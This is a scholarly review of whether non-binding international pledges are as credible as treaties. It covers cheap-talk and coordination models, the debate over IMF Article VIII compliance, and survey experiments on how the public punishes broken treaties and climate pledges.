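Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party has private information and sends a message, without any direct penalty for what it says, to another party, who then decides what to do. For example, a government might know how severe a disease outbreak is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Its neighbor wants border restrictions to match the severity, but the government wants them 10 points lighter.

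The government cannot credibly report an exact number, because it would be tempted to understate it and the neighbor would know this, but it can credibly say "mild" or "severe". If the neighbor takes "mild" to mean anything below 70 and "severe" to mean anything above, its best responses are the midpoints of those ranges, 35 and 85. At a severity of exactly 70, the government wants restrictions of 60, which is halfway between the two responses, so either word suits it equally. Below 70 it prefers to say "mild" and above 70 "severe", so the word it prefers is true in each case.

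The closer the two sides' interests, the more detail cheap talk can convey. The government could credibly distinguish three levels of severity if it wanted restrictions only 5 points lighter, but nothing it said would be informative if it wanted them 25 or more points lighter. Some vague summit declarations may therefore be honest communication between governments whose interests only partly overlap.

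*Cheap Talk* (1996), by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, offers two tests for messages about what a speaker will do, such as a state's pledge. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, gains by following through. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. "I will drive on the right" passes both tests. A promise to disarm fails both if the state would gain by cheating and would still want the other side to believe the promise.

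### A coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two neighboring countries inspect foreign ships and can each use procedure A or procedure B. Both gain if their procedures match, but the first country prefers A and the second prefers B. Each cell of the table lists the first country's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second country uses A | Second country uses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First country uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
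| **First country uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If each country chose by tossing a coin, their procedures would match half the time and each could expect 1.25. Now suppose they issue a non-binding pledge to use A. Neither gains by departing from it alone, because a country that did so would get 0. The second country prefers B, but it gets 2 under A, which is more than the 1.25 it could expect from tossing coins. The pledge therefore settles what both countries do, even though breaking it carries no penalty.

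Guzman and Meyer call the agreed choice a focal point, meaning an outcome that each side expects the other to choose. One of their examples is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, under which 27 members harmonize how they inspect ships for compliance with safety and pollution rules. Another is the choice of a host for the Olympic Games. Several states may want to host, but once the International Olympic Committee, which is not an organization of states, has picked a city, the losers do not stage rival Games.

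A treaty would work equally well with the payoffs in this table, and a cautious government might still prefer one. Guzman and Meyer point out that a state may not know its partner's payoffs, or may worry that they will change. An apparent coordination problem could be a prisoner's dilemma, or become one.

A powerful state can also move a focal point. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, consists of exporting states that follow non-binding guidelines on nuclear trade. Those guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal for such trade without going to the group first. Many members objected, but in September 2008 the group allowed the trade. Guzman and Meyer see this as a leading state updating a rule, and a realist could see a great power discarding one it disliked. Even so, the guidelines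 had prevented this trade for many years, and Congress had to change American law before it could begin.

Realists can also object that the payoffs leave out rivalry. Mearsheimer thinks states care mainly about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with each other. Suppose the second country counts each point its neighbor gains as a loss of more than two-thirds of a point. Agreeing on A gives it 2 and its neighbor 3, so it would rather have no match. Governments seldom feel this way about ship inspections, though they may about weapons.

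In the prisoner's dilemma, two states have promised to limit some activity, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement.

| | Second state keeps it | Second state breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First state keeps it** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **First state breaks it** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the second state keeps the agreement, the first gets 5 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it. If the second state breaks it, the first gets 2 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. The second state faces the same choice, so both break the agreement and get 2 each. A pledge changes none of these numbers. It also carries no information, because each state would like the other to believe its promise whatever it plans to do. (Whether real people behave this way is a question for laboratory experiments.)

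A penalty does change the payoffs. If the penalty for breaking the agreement is more than 2, each state does better by keeping it whatever the other does. With a smaller penalty of 1.5, a state that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it gets 3.5, less than the 4 it would get by keeping it too. If the other state breaks the agreement, a state gets 0.5 by also breaking it and 0 by keeping it. Each state therefore does better by keeping the agreement only if the other does. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which a promise can help to settle what each side expects.

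Treaty form could therefore matter even if it added only a little to the penalty. If the penalty were 0.5 for breaking a pledge and 1.5 for breaking a treaty, two states could cooperate under the treaty but not under the pledge. If the penalties were 0.1 and 0.3, treaty form would still triple the penalty, but both agreements would fail.

Repetition can have the same effect without any penalty. Suppose the two states face this choice repeatedly, and any breach ends their cooperation for good. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so it does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is always more than one in three. Guzman and Meyer think the 1909 Boundary Waters Treaty between the United States and Canada, for example, has lasted because each country knows that the other would respond to a breach by breaking the treaty too. They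 add that this mechanism works just as well for a pledge.

The threat that other states will respond in kind does not enforce every promise. A government that respects its citizens' rights is unlikely to start violating them because another government has done so. And if a small country broke a large environmental agreement, the other members would probably not abandon it in response. In such cases the penalty has to come from somewhere else, such as reputation or voters.

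### Pledges written for voters

Leaders also consider elections when they make international pledges. *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick 2025) models the effects under arrangements like the Paris Agreement on climate change, where governments choose their own targets, an international body publishes them, and nobody can enforce them. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but the targets are voluntary.

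In the model, a leader is either honest, with the same preferences as the typical voter, or captured by special interests that make action harder. Voters cannot tell which type they have. The leader makes an ambitious or a modest pledge, which takes no effort, and an international organization publishes an imperfect report of the pledge. The leader then decides how much effort to put into the common goal. Voters see a rough indication of that effort and decide whether to keep the leader.

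Without the organization, voters judge leaders by results. Honest leaders put in more effort because they find it less burdensome, and they win reelection more often. Both kinds of leader do more than they would on policy grounds alone because each wants to look honest.

Adding the organization doesn't change anyone's effort. If voters took an ambitious pledge as a sign of honesty, captured leaders would make ambitious pledges too. Honest leaders would then want to set themselves apart, even by pledging less, and captured leaders would copy that as well. In equilibrium, both kinds make ambitious pledges equally often, so voters learn nothing from the pledges, even if they are reported more accurately. Melnick suggests that international organizations might do better to show voters what leaders do.

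In Farrell and Rabin's terms, these pledges are not self-signaling, since every leader wants to seem honest. But this result depends on how Melnick models voters and governments. His voters care about what kind of leader they have and do not mind a broken promise in itself. If they punished broken promises, an ambitious pledge would be riskier for a captured leader than for an honest one, so it could be informative. The model also leaves out coordination, the situation in which cheap talk is most useful, by assuming that the benefit of one country's effort does not depend on how much the others do.

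### What each position predicts

The positions lead to different predictions:

| Position | Treaty compared with pledge | Pledge compared with no promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realism, as in Mearsheimer | Little or no difference | Little or no difference |
| Reputation, as in Guzman and Meyer | States keep the treaty more often, except in coordination problems | States comply somewhat more often |
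| Cheap-talk theory, if a breach costs nothing | No difference | Large effect in coordination problems, none in a single prisoner's dilemma |
| Voter politics, as in Melnick | No prediction | No additional effort |

Downs and Jones would add that a breach should reduce trust mainly on the same subject and among the same partners. If Brewster is right, observers should judge a treaty-breaker less harshly when it accepts the remedy the treaty provides.

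A good way to test these predictions is to look at promises that have become burdensome to keep. If states keep such treaties but drop similar non-binding pledges, realists are wrong that legal form doesn't matter. If states keep their pledges even in a prisoner's dilemma they don't expect to face again, breaking a pledge must harm them in some way.

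## Compliance records: do treaties change behavior or attract those who would comply anyway?

States keep most of the treaties they join. The international law scholar Louis Henkin observed that nearly every nation meets nearly all of its obligations nearly all the time. But *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* asks whether states comply because of the law or would have behaved the same way without it.

A high compliance rate does not show that treaties change behavior, because states choose which treaties to join. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares the problem to a drug trial in which people decide whether to take the drug. Those who take it may differ from the others in ways that affect their health, so comparing the two groups does not show what the drug did.

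Suppose 100 states could join a treaty. Without it, 60 of them would follow its rules 90% of the time, and the other 40 would follow them 30% of the time. If only the first 60 join, a kind of sorting called screening, members will comply three times as often as non-members even though the treaty has changed no state's behavior.

A treaty that only screens states still makes its members' promises more believable. A partner that could not tell the 100 states apart would expect any one of them to comply 66% of the time, but it could expect 90% from a state that had joined. It could also expect 90% if every state had joined and the treaty itself had raised their compliance to that rate. A government deciding whether to trust a member therefore does not need to know whether the treaty screened its members or changed their behavior.

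Diplomats who want to expand the treaty need to know whether it changes behavior or only screens, attracting states that would comply anyway. If it only screens and they pressed the 40 reluctant states into joining, members would comply 66% of the time, and joining would no longer indicate which states are likely to comply. Screening also favors treaties over pledges only if some of the reluctant states would sign a pledge but not a treaty.

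### A currency rule at the International Monetary Fund

The best-known attempt to separate the two effects is Simmons (2000), *International Law and State Behavior*, which studied Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, so importers can get foreign currency to pay their bills abroad. Acceptance is voluntary, legally binding and permanent. Members that have not accepted the article may keep the restrictions they had when they joined, with no deadline for removing them.

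The data cover 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Some countries accepted the obligation and then ignored it. The Dominican Republic, for example, was committed for all 31 years and had restrictions in every one, but 38 members had perfect records. By von Stein's count of the same data, committed countries had restrictions in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for uncommitted countries.

Some of that gap of 50 percentage points arose because committed countries had stronger economies. Simmons used a statistical model to compare countries with similar growth, currency reserves, trade conditions and IMF borrowing. One year after its last restriction, an uncommitted country had an 87% chance of imposing restrictions and a similar committed country had a 69% chance, a difference of 18 points. The difference peaked at about 27 points after two years, then fell to about 2 points after five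 years and practically zero after six. Simmons argues that the commitment matters most in the first few years, when the economy is still fragile and officials can easily bring the controls back.

The IMF did little to enforce the rule, and countries that borrowed from it were more likely to break the rule. Simmons thinks that traders and investors enforced it instead, by taking their business to countries that kept their word. Countries that had committed to the rule broke it more often when their neighbors did, perhaps because traders and investors forgive a breach that is common. They broke it much less often if they had a strong reputation for the rule of law at home, and so had more to lose. These patterns fit the reputation theory, but they might also appear if law-abiding countries preferred open markets.

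Von Stein points out that the IMF was screening countries, usually encouraging members to remove their restrictions before urging them to accept Article VIII. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and the drop began about four years before acceptance. During those four years, these countries were no more likely to have restrictions than similar countries that had already accepted.

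A government's desire for an open economy may affect both whether it accepts the article and whether it follows it, but economic data cannot measure that desire. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together to predict which countries accept the article, which committed countries impose restrictions, and which uncommitted countries do. The method allows for hidden influences that make a country both more likely to accept and less likely to impose restrictions, and von Stein found strong signs of them among the committed countries.

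After this correction, the commitment made restrictions 13 points less likely in a country's first year without them. From the second year on, it made almost no difference, although the standard method had estimated a 23-point effect for the second year. Depending on the year, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the standard estimate. Von Stein concludes that Article VIII mostly screens governments, because qualifying takes enough effort to deter those that do not mean to comply. This is the sunk-cost idea, except that the effort goes into meeting the IMF's informal entry requirements rather than winning a ratification fight.

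Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, which agrees that treaties screen but argues that they can also constrain. A government that meant to comply when it ratified may later be tempted to cheat, and it then has a reputation to protect. They also explain the years before acceptance differently. A country may lift its restrictions early to make sure it can keep its coming promise, in which case the improvement is part of the treaty's effect.

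Von Stein had considered a similar explanation, that countries were trying to build a good reputation in advance, and had given two reasons to doubt it. Restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after acceptance, which is odd if governments were trying to impress investors. Countries that eventually accepted had also restricted payments less than countries that never accepted, even long before acceptance. But the relapse is also a problem for von Stein's argument, since a reliable screen would have kept out the countries that relapsed.

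In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins argue that von Stein changed several features of the original model at once and then attributed the entire difference in results to selection. When they reran von Stein's model without the correction for hidden influences, the estimated effect one year after the last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between the two papers came from other choices, mainly how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. They also found that one of von Stein's variables marked the years after acceptance and so predicted acceptance perfectly, which prevents the method from giving reliable estimates however much data there is.

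These criticisms weaken the claim that selection explains most of the effect, but they don't show that the effect lasts. Even without the disputed correction, the effect fell to about 2 points two years after the last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins emphasize the earliest years because they think a country that avoids restrictions then will probably continue to avoid them.

They then tried a different method, matching countries that accepted Article VIII with similar countries that did not. Of the 66 accepting countries they could observe from four years before acceptance to one year after, they found good matches for 42 to 47, depending on how they filled in missing data. The two countries in each pair had imposed restrictions equally often over the previous four years, and the two groups had similar economies. To capture political will, they also compared the countries' openness to foreign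 capital, their membership in the world trade system and how democratic they were. In the year after acceptance, countries that had accepted were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

That interval is compatible with a small effect or a very large one. Matching is also reliable only if the paired countries had no important hidden differences, and one could easily have arisen in the year of acceptance. The IMF generally did not let a country accept the article while it still had restrictions, so a government that suddenly came to favor open markets would have lifted its restrictions and accepted at about the same time, while its match did neither. The treaty would have caused the change only if the government lifted the restrictions in order to qualify.

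The commitment probably discouraged restrictions for a year or two, but it is hard to say by how much. Even a precise estimate would not show how much of the effect came from the commitment being legally binding, because the uncommitted countries had made no pledge to lift their restrictions, not even a non-binding one. Simmons thinks the commitment worked partly by setting a clear standard and partly through regular consultations with IMF staff, and a non-binding code could provide both.

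### Easy promises and enforcement

States choose what their treaties require as well as which ones to join, so compliance may be high because the requirements are easy to meet. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) against scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties even though enforcement is rare. They concluded that violations mostly result from vague rules, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that help and discussion work better than punishment.

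Governments that cannot enforce a demanding treaty may write an undemanding one and then keep it, so a good compliance record does not show that enforcement is unnecessary. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears about equally few mistakes in both. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

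In their model, the punishment needed to enforce an agreement can grow quickly as the promised cuts deepen. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. Each would gain by cheating, but the other can retaliate by raising its own tariffs. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each side expects two rounds of retaliation for a breach. With the numbers they chose, even the threat of permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

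Some well-known treaties were shallow. SALT II, which the superpowers observed for years without ratifying it, would have let their strategic nuclear arsenals grow by 50% to 70%, so their restraint is less surprising. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. In trade, by contrast, governments took on much deeper obligations over time and strengthened enforcement as they did. Before the World Trade Organization was created, a country that lost a trade dispute could block retaliation, and members had used sanctions only once. Now the winner can retaliate unless every member objects.

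Downs and colleagues acknowledge some apparent exceptions. At the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on deep cuts, including about 30% of strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, in treaties that had no provision for enforcement. They discount these cases because the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behavior is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because a defender can explain away almost any deep agreement that lacked enforcement by saying that the parties' interests had changed.

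A later synthesis of studies on what treaties achieve, published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in 2022, also points to enforcement. As *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarizes it, treaties have often failed to produce their intended results, except in trade and finance. Those that succeed do so partly by changing norms, and an enforcement mechanism is the main design feature that could make treaties more effective. Enforcement can happen outside courts. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published plan for a review of this kind, includes "naming and shaming" as a mechanism, along with fines and legal penalties.

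Article VIII, the most closely studied treaty commitment, is a financial rule, and finance is one of the two fields in which treaties do best. Its modest effect therefore probably overstates what treaties on other subjects achieve. The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem, because states may accept enforcement more readily when they already want what the treaty is meant to achieve. But if states reserve enforcement for promises that are hard to keep, a simple comparison of treaties with and without it will understate its usefulness.

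If Downs and colleagues are right, a demanding promise is believable only if breaking it would bring enough punishment. They suspect that the most effective punishment comes from states acting on their own, and states can often punish a broken non-binding pledge in the same way. Turning a demanding pledge into a treaty would therefore make it more believable only if it led other states to punish a breach more severely.

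### When states choose the form

American practice offers a closer comparison of forms, although Senate treaties and executive agreements are equally binding between states. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko found that Senate treaties last longer than executive agreements, counting an agreement as ended when it dropped off the US government's list of treaties in force. The difference remained after Nyarko allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president and whether the president's opponents controlled Congress.

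Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many agreements end because the parties designed them to. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on American farm exports, changing the goods and quantities as market conditions changed. Nyarko's measure would count each expiry as a failure, although the two governments kept cooperating.

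Koremenos examined 76 agreements involving the United States, taken from a random sample of 234 agreements in the UN's treaty register, to see how common this is. Executive agreements were far more likely than Senate treaties to have a fixed end date and to deal with uncertain conditions, such as fluctuating crop prices, that give states good reason to renegotiate every few years. If the problem an agreement addresses determines both its form and its planned lifespan, Senate approval may have nothing to do with how long it lasts. The sample is small, but the objection is serious because Nyarko did not control for planned duration.

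An agreement's duration is also a poor guide to whether the parties comply with it. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 expired on schedule, and Koremenos thinks it required more of the United States than the permanent treaty against racial discrimination does. The Dominican Republic was committed to Article VIII throughout the period covered by Simmons's data but kept its restrictions in place the whole time.

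The same difficulty affects any comparison of treaties with pledges, because governments choose the form with the content in mind. Suppose that treaty form always makes a promise 10 points more likely to be kept. States keep easy promises 90% of the time as treaties and 80% as pledges, and hard promises 50% of the time as treaties and 40% as pledges. The compliance records then depend heavily on which promises get which form:

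| How states assign the forms | Treaties kept | Pledges kept | Apparent effect of treaty form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of treaties and 20% of pledges are easy | 82% | 48% | +34 points |
| Half of each are easy | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| 20% of treaties and 80% of pledges are easy | 58% | 72% | −14 points |

In the last row pledges look better than treaties, although every promise in the example would be safer as a treaty.

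Comparisons of compliance records may be biased in favor of either treaties or non-binding pledges. *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017) argues that democratic leaders are wary of highly legalized environmental treaties because compliance may be difficult and voters may punish failure. If leaders therefore make their hardest promises in softer form, treaties will look more effective than they are. But states can also use pledges for coordination problems, in which nobody gains by cheating, and this will exaggerate the effect of pledges. Compliance records alone do not show which error is larger.

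The record of a single pledge is just as hard to interpret. The World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad is meant to protect poorer countries from losing their doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that most well-placed informants in four high-income countries saw no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, either eleven months or four years after its adoption.

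The code's lack of legal force is an obvious possible reason it changed little. But the study draws on earlier work by Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen, who argued that even a binding health treaty needs to suit its members' interests, have institutions that promote compliance, and attract advocates with the resources to push for it. A treaty on recruitment that didn't meet these conditions might have changed as little as the code did.

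## Survey experiments: do publics and experts punish broken pledges less than broken treaties?

Governments choose the legal form of real agreements, but survey researchers can assign it at random. They can describe the same promise and breach to everyone, tell half the respondents that the promise was a treaty and half that it was a pledge, and compare how harshly each group judges the leader who broke it. Few researchers have done exactly this. Most have studied only broken treaties or only broken pledges, so the comparison is mostly indirect.

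### How a survey experiment works

Respondents read a vignette, a short description of something a government has done or might do, and say whether they approve. Everyone reads the same text except for one or two details that a computer assigns at random. Because the groups that read different versions otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference in their answers must come from those details.

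An experiment needs three versions of its scenario to isolate the effect of legal form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president imposes a tariff. Respondents' approval is 60% if the country had promised nothing, 50% if it had made a non-binding pledge not to impose the tariff, and 46% if it had promised this in a treaty. The audience cost is then 10 points for breaking the pledge and 14 for breaking the treaty, so legal form accounts for 4 points. An experiment with only the no-promise and treaty versions would show the 14-point loss, but not how much of it came from breaking the law and how much from breaking a promise.

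A 4-point difference is also hard to detect. With 1,000 respondents per version and approval near 50%, luck alone can easily produce a gap that large. Researchers would need about 2,450 respondents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point effect. Most of the experiments below had fewer than that in total.

### Broken treaties

In 2008 Michael Tomz reported an experiment in which American respondents read randomly chosen arguments for or against an embargo on imports from Burma. According to *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012), those who read that the embargo would violate international law were 17% more likely to oppose it than those who did not. But any additional argument against a policy might reduce support for it, whether or not the argument mentions law.

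Chaudoin's own experiment allowed for this. About 3,500 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read that the president had restricted imports of metal brackets from Europe to protect jobs at an American manufacturer. One group read no argument against the restrictions, and 68.8% of them approved. Among those who read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization, 58.0% approved. A third group read only a vague warning about adverse consequences, and 64.5% approved. Breaking the agreement therefore lowered approval by 10.8 points compared with no argument, but by only 6.5 points compared with an empty one. (A warning that construction companies would lay off workers hardly mattered, with approval at 67.5%.)

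Chaudoin also asked respondents for their views on trade. Learning about the broken agreement lowered approval by 14.0 points among people with no view, by 5.2 among supporters of free trade and by 6.3 among opponents. Chaudoin concludes that a broken agreement matters mainly to people without a firm opinion on the policy. The data support this only weakly, because the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the vague warning produced a drop more than half as large in the same group.

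A follow-up survey gave the idea better support. Some respondents first answered questions that encouraged them to worry about losing jobs to foreign competition. The broken agreement lowered approval by only 2.4 points among them, compared with about 10 points among the others. If this holds generally, audience costs are smallest when voters care most about the policy, which may also be when leaders are most tempted to break a promise.

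*Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, a 2021 review by Chilton and Linos, found that arguments from international laws or norms typically moved American opinion toward compliance by 4 to 20 points. At the low end, an experiment by Chilton found that telling Americans that solitary confinement violated human rights treaties their country had signed reduced support for it by 4 points, compared with giving them general information about human rights. Results elsewhere are more mixed. In countries where international law is highly politicized, such as Israel and Turkey, some experiments have found that people supported a policy or their government more after learning of a violation.

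Most of these experiments ask people to judge their own government, but the review also describes one in which Tomz and Dustin Tingley asked Americans about foreign polluters. When a treaty was involved, support was 14 points higher for trade sanctions and 11 points higher for publicly criticizing the polluter. This suggests that breaking a treaty can also provoke punishment from abroad, but breaking a pledge might have had a similar effect.

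### Broken pledges

The best-studied pledges are countries' voluntary emissions targets under the Paris Agreement. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 American adults to imagine a future in which the United States had either joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%, or refused to join and pledged nothing. Respondents then chose between policies, two at a time. A 25% cut would add $32 a month to the average household's energy costs, a 10% cut would add $10, and no cut would add no cost.

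The pledge raised the share of respondents who preferred the 25% cut to doing nothing from 64% to 78%. It had a larger effect on the choice between the two cuts, raising support for the more ambitious one from 36% to 65%. Among Republicans, the pledge raised support for the 25% cut over doing nothing from 46% to 66%.

A pledge could also reduce support for ambitious policies. When the United States had promised a cut of only 10%, support for a 25% cut fell from 36% to 28%. Respondents seem to have judged policies against the promised number, which suggests that the content of a pledge can matter as much as its existence.

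These effects are as large as those of many treaty experiments, but the design probably exaggerates them. Each policy was labeled as honoring or violating the pledge, a reminder voters rarely get. The experiment also combined joining a treaty with announcing a target, so it does not show what effect the same target would have had in a declaration.

Tingley and Tomz examined criticism from abroad in a second set of experiments, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*. All 2,884 American respondents in the main experiment read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged a 25% cut. The researchers varied what the government did next and whether many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

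| What the United States did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that delivered everything it had promised was only 9 points more popular than one that delivered a fifth of it. If foreign countries criticized the government only when it fell short, the gap was about 30 points. The public therefore largely forgave partial compliance unless other governments objected, and governments can object to broken pledges as well as broken treaties.

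This experiment had no version in which the United States had made no pledge, so the low approval for doing nothing (17%) does not measure audience costs. Many respondents would have disliked inaction even without a pledge.

In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) tried to separate the two reactions. In one of their experiments, 1,232 Americans read that the United States had pledged at an international conference to cut its emissions by 65%. The vignette did not mention a treaty, so it resembles a summit pledge more than the Paris experiments do. A later president's policies either kept the country on course or prevented it from meeting the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was 0.45 lower when the policies broke the pledge.

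Much of that gap probably reflects views on climate policy. The sample included more than three times as many Democrats as Republicans, and Democrats reacted much more strongly. When other big emitters were also missing their targets, breaking the pledge lowered approval by 0.56 among Democrats and 0.13 among Republicans.

To hold policy constant, the researchers told about 2,000 other Americans that a president had expanded support for electric vehicles and renewable energy after the country had made a climate pledge. Half also read that independent monitors had found these policies made the country much more likely to meet its target. Reading this raised approval by 0.037, less than a tenth of the earlier gap. Even that may overstate how much people value a kept promise, because they may have been pleased only that the policies were working. But the experiment measured the reward for keeping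 a pledge, and the punishment for breaking one could be larger.

Approval of a president who broke the pledge depended somewhat on other countries' behavior, averaging 0.25 when other big emitters were keeping their pledges and 0.31 when they were not. Approval of a president who kept the pledge was about the same either way. Casler and colleagues also summarize related 2019 work by Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer, who found that information about other countries' behavior did not change what American and Chinese citizens thought about the design of climate agreements. Publics in both countries may therefore tolerate some broken commitments by others without turning against the agreement.

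### Experiments that vary legal form

The treaty experiments and the pledge experiments cover different subjects and use different questions. These differences could easily outweigh the effect of legal form, so comparing the two sets does not show whether voters punish broken pledges or broken treaties more. Experiments that vary only whether the promise is binding are rare, and there appear to be none on AI agreements.

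The closest test of this question is an experiment on torture by the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace. As Chilton and Linos describe it, Americans who read that torturing captured combatants would violate their country's international legal commitments were about 6% less likely to support it. Wallace also varied the design of the agreement. How strongly it bound its members made little difference to respondents' views, which depended more on how precise its rules were and how far it left enforcement to a third party. This fits the suspicion that some of treaties' apparent advantage comes from features that negotiators could also give a pledge. But torture is an unusual subject, since many people object to it morally regardless of any agreement.

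Another of Chaudoin's follow-up surveys, with about 500 respondents, gave different reasons for objecting to the import restrictions. One version emphasized that the United States would be breaking a promise, another that a World Trade Organization court would rule the restrictions illegal, and a third that Europe would retaliate. Each lowered approval by 10 to 12 points. If illegality mattered much more to people than a broken promise, the legal version should have lowered approval much more. However, with only about 125 people per version, chance could produce a 12-point gap between any two of them. All three versions also mentioned that the restrictions violated free trade agreements, so even the people who read about a broken promise knew that the promise was part of a formal agreement.

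Tingley and Tomz's first Paris experiment included a small test of enforcement, in which only some respondents read a sentence explaining that the agreement was voluntary. The sentence made no difference. Respondents may have already assumed that the agreement was voluntary, in which case the test was uninformative. They may instead have thought that a country should keep its word whether or not anyone can punish it, or expected a breach to have serious consequences that the agreement did not mention. Either of these explanations would suggest that pledges can be credible without formal enforcement.

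International recommendations can influence opinion even when a country has promised nothing. Chilton and Linos report experiments in which Americans considered raising taxes to pay for universal health insurance and paid maternity leave. Support rose more when respondents learned that the United Nations recommended these policies than when they learned that American experts recommended them or that most developed countries had adopted them. The effects were about 10 points, similar to those of many arguments based on binding law. Some of what looks like respect for treaties may therefore be respect for international opinion.

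A survey experiment in Japan was designed to distinguish respect for law from a wish to do what other countries do. It covered four practices that critics consider contrary to international law: the death penalty, commercial whaling, requiring married couples to share a surname, and leaving hate speech unpunished. Some respondents read that the practices violated international law and that Japan's constitution requires the country to comply with treaties it has ratified. This changed opinion on some of the practices. Reading that they were rare in other industrialized countries had no statistically significant effect on opinion about any of them.

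The Japanese result is the best evidence here that legal duty matters to the public, though it shows only that it matters more than foreign custom. The experiment did not test a pledge, which creates an expectation without a legal duty. The message about legal duty also appealed to the national constitution, so respondents may have been defending their own country's law. That motive could still strengthen support for treaties, but not for pledges, in countries whose constitutions give treaties domestic force.

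The public seems to react mainly to the broken promise and only a little to its legal status. None of these experiments was precise enough to rule out an additional penalty of a few points for breaking a treaty.

### What activists and experts expect

Professional activists have more experience than most voters in holding governments to their promises. In *How Activists Perceive the Utility of International Law*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 243 of them, 111 working on the environment and 132 on human rights. Each considered a binding and a non-binding agreement in their own field, set in a newly democratic, middle-income country whose courts were not yet fully independent. They rated how the absence of each agreement would change the influence of organizations like theirs, on a scale from −50 (a lot less) to +50 (a lot more).

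The environmental activists valued the binding agreement more. They thought losing the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement of principles from 1992, would reduce their influence by 10.1 points. Losing the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty from the same conference, would reduce it by 8.6 points more. The human rights activists saw no significant difference overall between the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the binding International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

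These agreements differ in more than legal form. The environmental activists were judging their ability to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The Framework Convention is about those emissions, while the Rio Declaration covers many other subjects too, which probably made the treaty look more useful. The Universal Declaration dates from 1948 and is among the best-known international texts. Its standing suggests that a pledge can become as useful to activists as a treaty, but most pledges will never be that well known.

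Both groups thought a treaty was more useful in litigation. Activists usually need a binding commitment to take a government to court. For human rights activists, litigation was the only strategy for which legal form mattered. They thought the declaration worked as well as the treaty for publicly holding governments to their stated principles and for persuading powerful allies to pressure those governments.

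Both groups also thought that international agreements, even the non-binding ones, helped them more with such pressure and with lawsuits than with gathering information or helping governments build the capacity to comply. This finding counts against the idea that pledges work only by encouraging discussion, and suggests that people can use them to make a breach more damaging for a government.

In 2022, David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg asked experts how credible countries' climate pledges were. Their survey measured whether experts expected governments to keep these promises, but it cannot show whether the experts would have trusted a treaty more, because it did not include the same targets in binding form.

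### From survey answers to political punishment

All participants in a survey experiment learn about the breach, but many voters would never hear of it. Even in Chaudoin's survey, which took about ten minutes, only two-thirds of those who read that the trade restrictions violated free trade agreements could pick out that argument at the end. Tingley and Tomz therefore describe their results as the potential effects of foreign criticism, and expect the actual effects to depend on how many people hear it.

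If a breach lowers approval by 10 points among voters who know about it, and only 20% of voters do, the leader loses 2 points overall. Legal form could affect how many voters hear of a breach, which vignettes cannot measure. If a lawsuit or a memorable ratification debate meant that 40% of voters heard about a broken treaty, the leader would lose 4 points, even if those voters did not care about legal status.

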